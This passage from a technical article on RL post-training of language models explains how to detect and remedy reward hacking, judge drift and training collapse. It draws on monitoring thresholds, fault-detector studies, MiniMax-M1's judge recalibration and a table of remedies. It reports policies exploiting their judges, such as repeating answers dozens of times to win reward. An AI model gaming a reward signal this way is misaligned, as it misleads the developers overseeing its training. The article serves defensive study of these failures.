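Entropy takes almost no extra compute to monitor, so it is a useful early warning. In a review of 74 of their own training runs, Li and colleagues compared each run's entropy with its average over the first ten steps. They counted a run as collapsed if entropy fell below 0.35 times that average, and as diverging if it rose above 1.8 times. For a run that starts at 0.32, the limits are 0.11 and 0.58. Some decline is normal, and in three healthy runs entropy fell from 0.32 to about 0.21 over 300 steps. These thresholds come from one research project that did not study judges that change during training, so they are a starting point for other systems.

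A run can also fail while staying well within these limits. When Li and colleagues used their frozen critic's length-adjusted score directly as the reward, accuracy on a mathematics contest rose to 29.2% and then fell to 16.2%, below the starting policy's 21.2%. Entropy barely changed, going from 0.322 near peak accuracy to 0.312 at step 250, and the critic's average score stayed close to the true share of solved training problems. Anyone reading the solutions would have noticed the change, because the policy stated its answer about twice per solution at the start, four times near peak accuracy and 68 times at step 250.

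Combining several signals catches more faults, but it works much better for obvious faults than for subtle ones. In *Towards Robust LLM Post-Training*, Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2026) introduced 16 kinds of fault into 768 runs on an arithmetic task. Their detector used signals such as reward, KL divergence, entropy and answer length. On a scale that penalises both false alarms and missed faults, it scored 88% for obvious faults and 74% for subtle ones. Its score for naming the type of fault was 86% for obvious faults and 42% for subtle ones. The study had only 11 normal runs, too few to estimate false alarms reliably, and none of its 16 faults was a cycle between policy and judge.

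A language model then changed the settings of faulty runs and restarted them. The detector's severity score fell in 46% of cases. It would have fallen in about half of them by chance alone, so this does not show that the repairs worked.

*Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* describes KL divergence as the default signal of overoptimisation, but a policy can diverge just as much by improving as by exploiting the judge. The survey also describes watching for one feature at a time, such as length or formatting, as unsustainable, and covers methods that look for unusual patterns in the models' internal activations instead. Those methods might flag an exploit nobody has named, but someone still has to read the flagged answers to check whether they are bad.

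### Recalibrating a judge in production

*MiniMax-M1* (2025), the technical report on MiniMax's open-weight reasoning model, describes repairs to a judge during a run. The judges that scored open-ended answers gave longer ones higher scores, whether or not the reasoning was better. MiniMax first tried to remove this bias before policy training, using answers of varied length and quality, adversarial examples and changes to the judge's architecture. These measures often failed once the policy began training against the judge.

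The developers monitored answer length throughout training and recalibrated the judge immediately if answers grew longer without gains in task success or depth of reasoning. They also clipped and normalised rewards to limit the influence of extreme scores. The report gives no threshold for recalibration and no comparison with an uncorrected run, so it does not measure the benefit of these steps.

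Answer length is a poor warning sign of instability unless it is tracked alongside a measure of success. During the training of MiniMax's M1, accuracy on one mathematics contest rose from 68% to 80% as average answers grew beyond 20,000 tokens. In a later stage, the ends of long answers became garbled. Wrong answers had lengthened faster than right ones, so most of the training signal near the length limit was negative. This imbalance, rather than the judge, caused the garbling. To correct it, MiniMax rebalanced the loss, reduced the size of updates and stopped repetitive answers early.

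Moonshot AI instead kept training Kimi K2's critic throughout the run, and Meta checks its chat-character models between rounds.

### Matching remedies to causes

| Remedy | When it fits | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Slow the policy | Entropy or KL divergence changes abruptly, or exploits spread before the next judge update | Training records, but not from loops with a changing judge |
| Refit the judge before the policy | Swings grow from round to round | Plausible, from small mathematical models |
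| Restore old data | Accuracy on older samples falls and old habits return | Experiments with simulated labels |
| Restart the policy | The judge is accurate again, but the policy does not recover | An experiment with small models |
| Add penalties for known exploits | New habits keep replacing old ones | One study, with a fixed reward model |
| Add outside labels | The judge approves answers that outside labels reject | Experiments, mostly with labels from an answer checker |
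| Reset the approval cut-off | Approval drifts, but the judge still ranks answers well | Plausible |
| Freeze the judge | An update makes the judge worse on current samples | Experiments, as a temporary measure |

The best evidence for slowing the policy's training comes from Li and colleagues' 74 runs. Of the 29 runs with several policy updates per batch of answers, 23 collapsed or diverged, compared with 8 of the 45 with one update per batch. All 25 runs that made one update per 1,024 answers stayed stable. The runs also differed in their starting models, length limits and rewards, so the number of updates may not explain the whole difference. In the Google DeepMind experiments, slower training only postponed the decline, while a small constant in the policy update prevented it.

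**Refitting the judge before updating the policy** was the more stable order in the two-answer model, but evidence from language models is weak, and in PRIME the order made little difference to the policy's training reward. The change is easy enough to try when swings are growing, although it can't restore what a judge has forgotten.

Restoring old data affects the judge, while restarting affects the policy, so a run may need both, as in Wolf and colleagues' best configuration. Developers should check a sample of the old labels for misleading patterns before restoring them.

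Retraining the judge on more examples of each exploit may not stop the policy from exploiting it. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* retrained a reward model on the exploits its method had discovered, and the policy still exploited the new version. Adding penalties during training produced better policies than using the reward model alone, but a person or a model still has to recognise each exploit first. Shorter rounds should also limit how far an exploit spreads, though this is an inference from the two-answer model.

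**Adding outside labels.** Li and colleagues measured how much labels from an answer checker reduced the drift in a frozen critic's approval rate. The rate began within about a percentage point of the true share of solved problems, but after 300 steps without labels it was 4.5 to 5.4 points too high. When the checker supplied the reward for a random half of the answers, the critic's approval rate on the other half was 2.6 points too high. The critic's ranking of answers had not measurably worsened in either case, so resetting the approval cut-off on a few hundred freshly labelled answers might have been enough to correct the rate. If the ranking is wrong, a new cut-off won't help and the judge needs retraining.

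Before each update to the judge takes effect, developers can compare the old and new versions on current answers that neither has trained on. If the new version is less accurate, they can freeze the judge at the old version while they look for the cause. If the judge has begun to approve everything, they should go back to an earlier version before freezing it, because freezing a lenient judge keeps it lenient. Penalising uniform approval may help prevent a recurrence. While the judge is frozen, policy training should continue only briefly.

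Whatever the remedy, developers need a rule for when to stop. The survey by Zhang and colleagues describes a method that ends a run after several consecutive declines in an outside evaluation and keeps the best saved policy. From that point, developers can continue two copies of the run for the same number of steps, one with the remedy and one without, and have people or a checker grade fresh answers from both. If only the judge's scores differ between the copies, the remedy has changed the judge's scale and not the quality of the answers.
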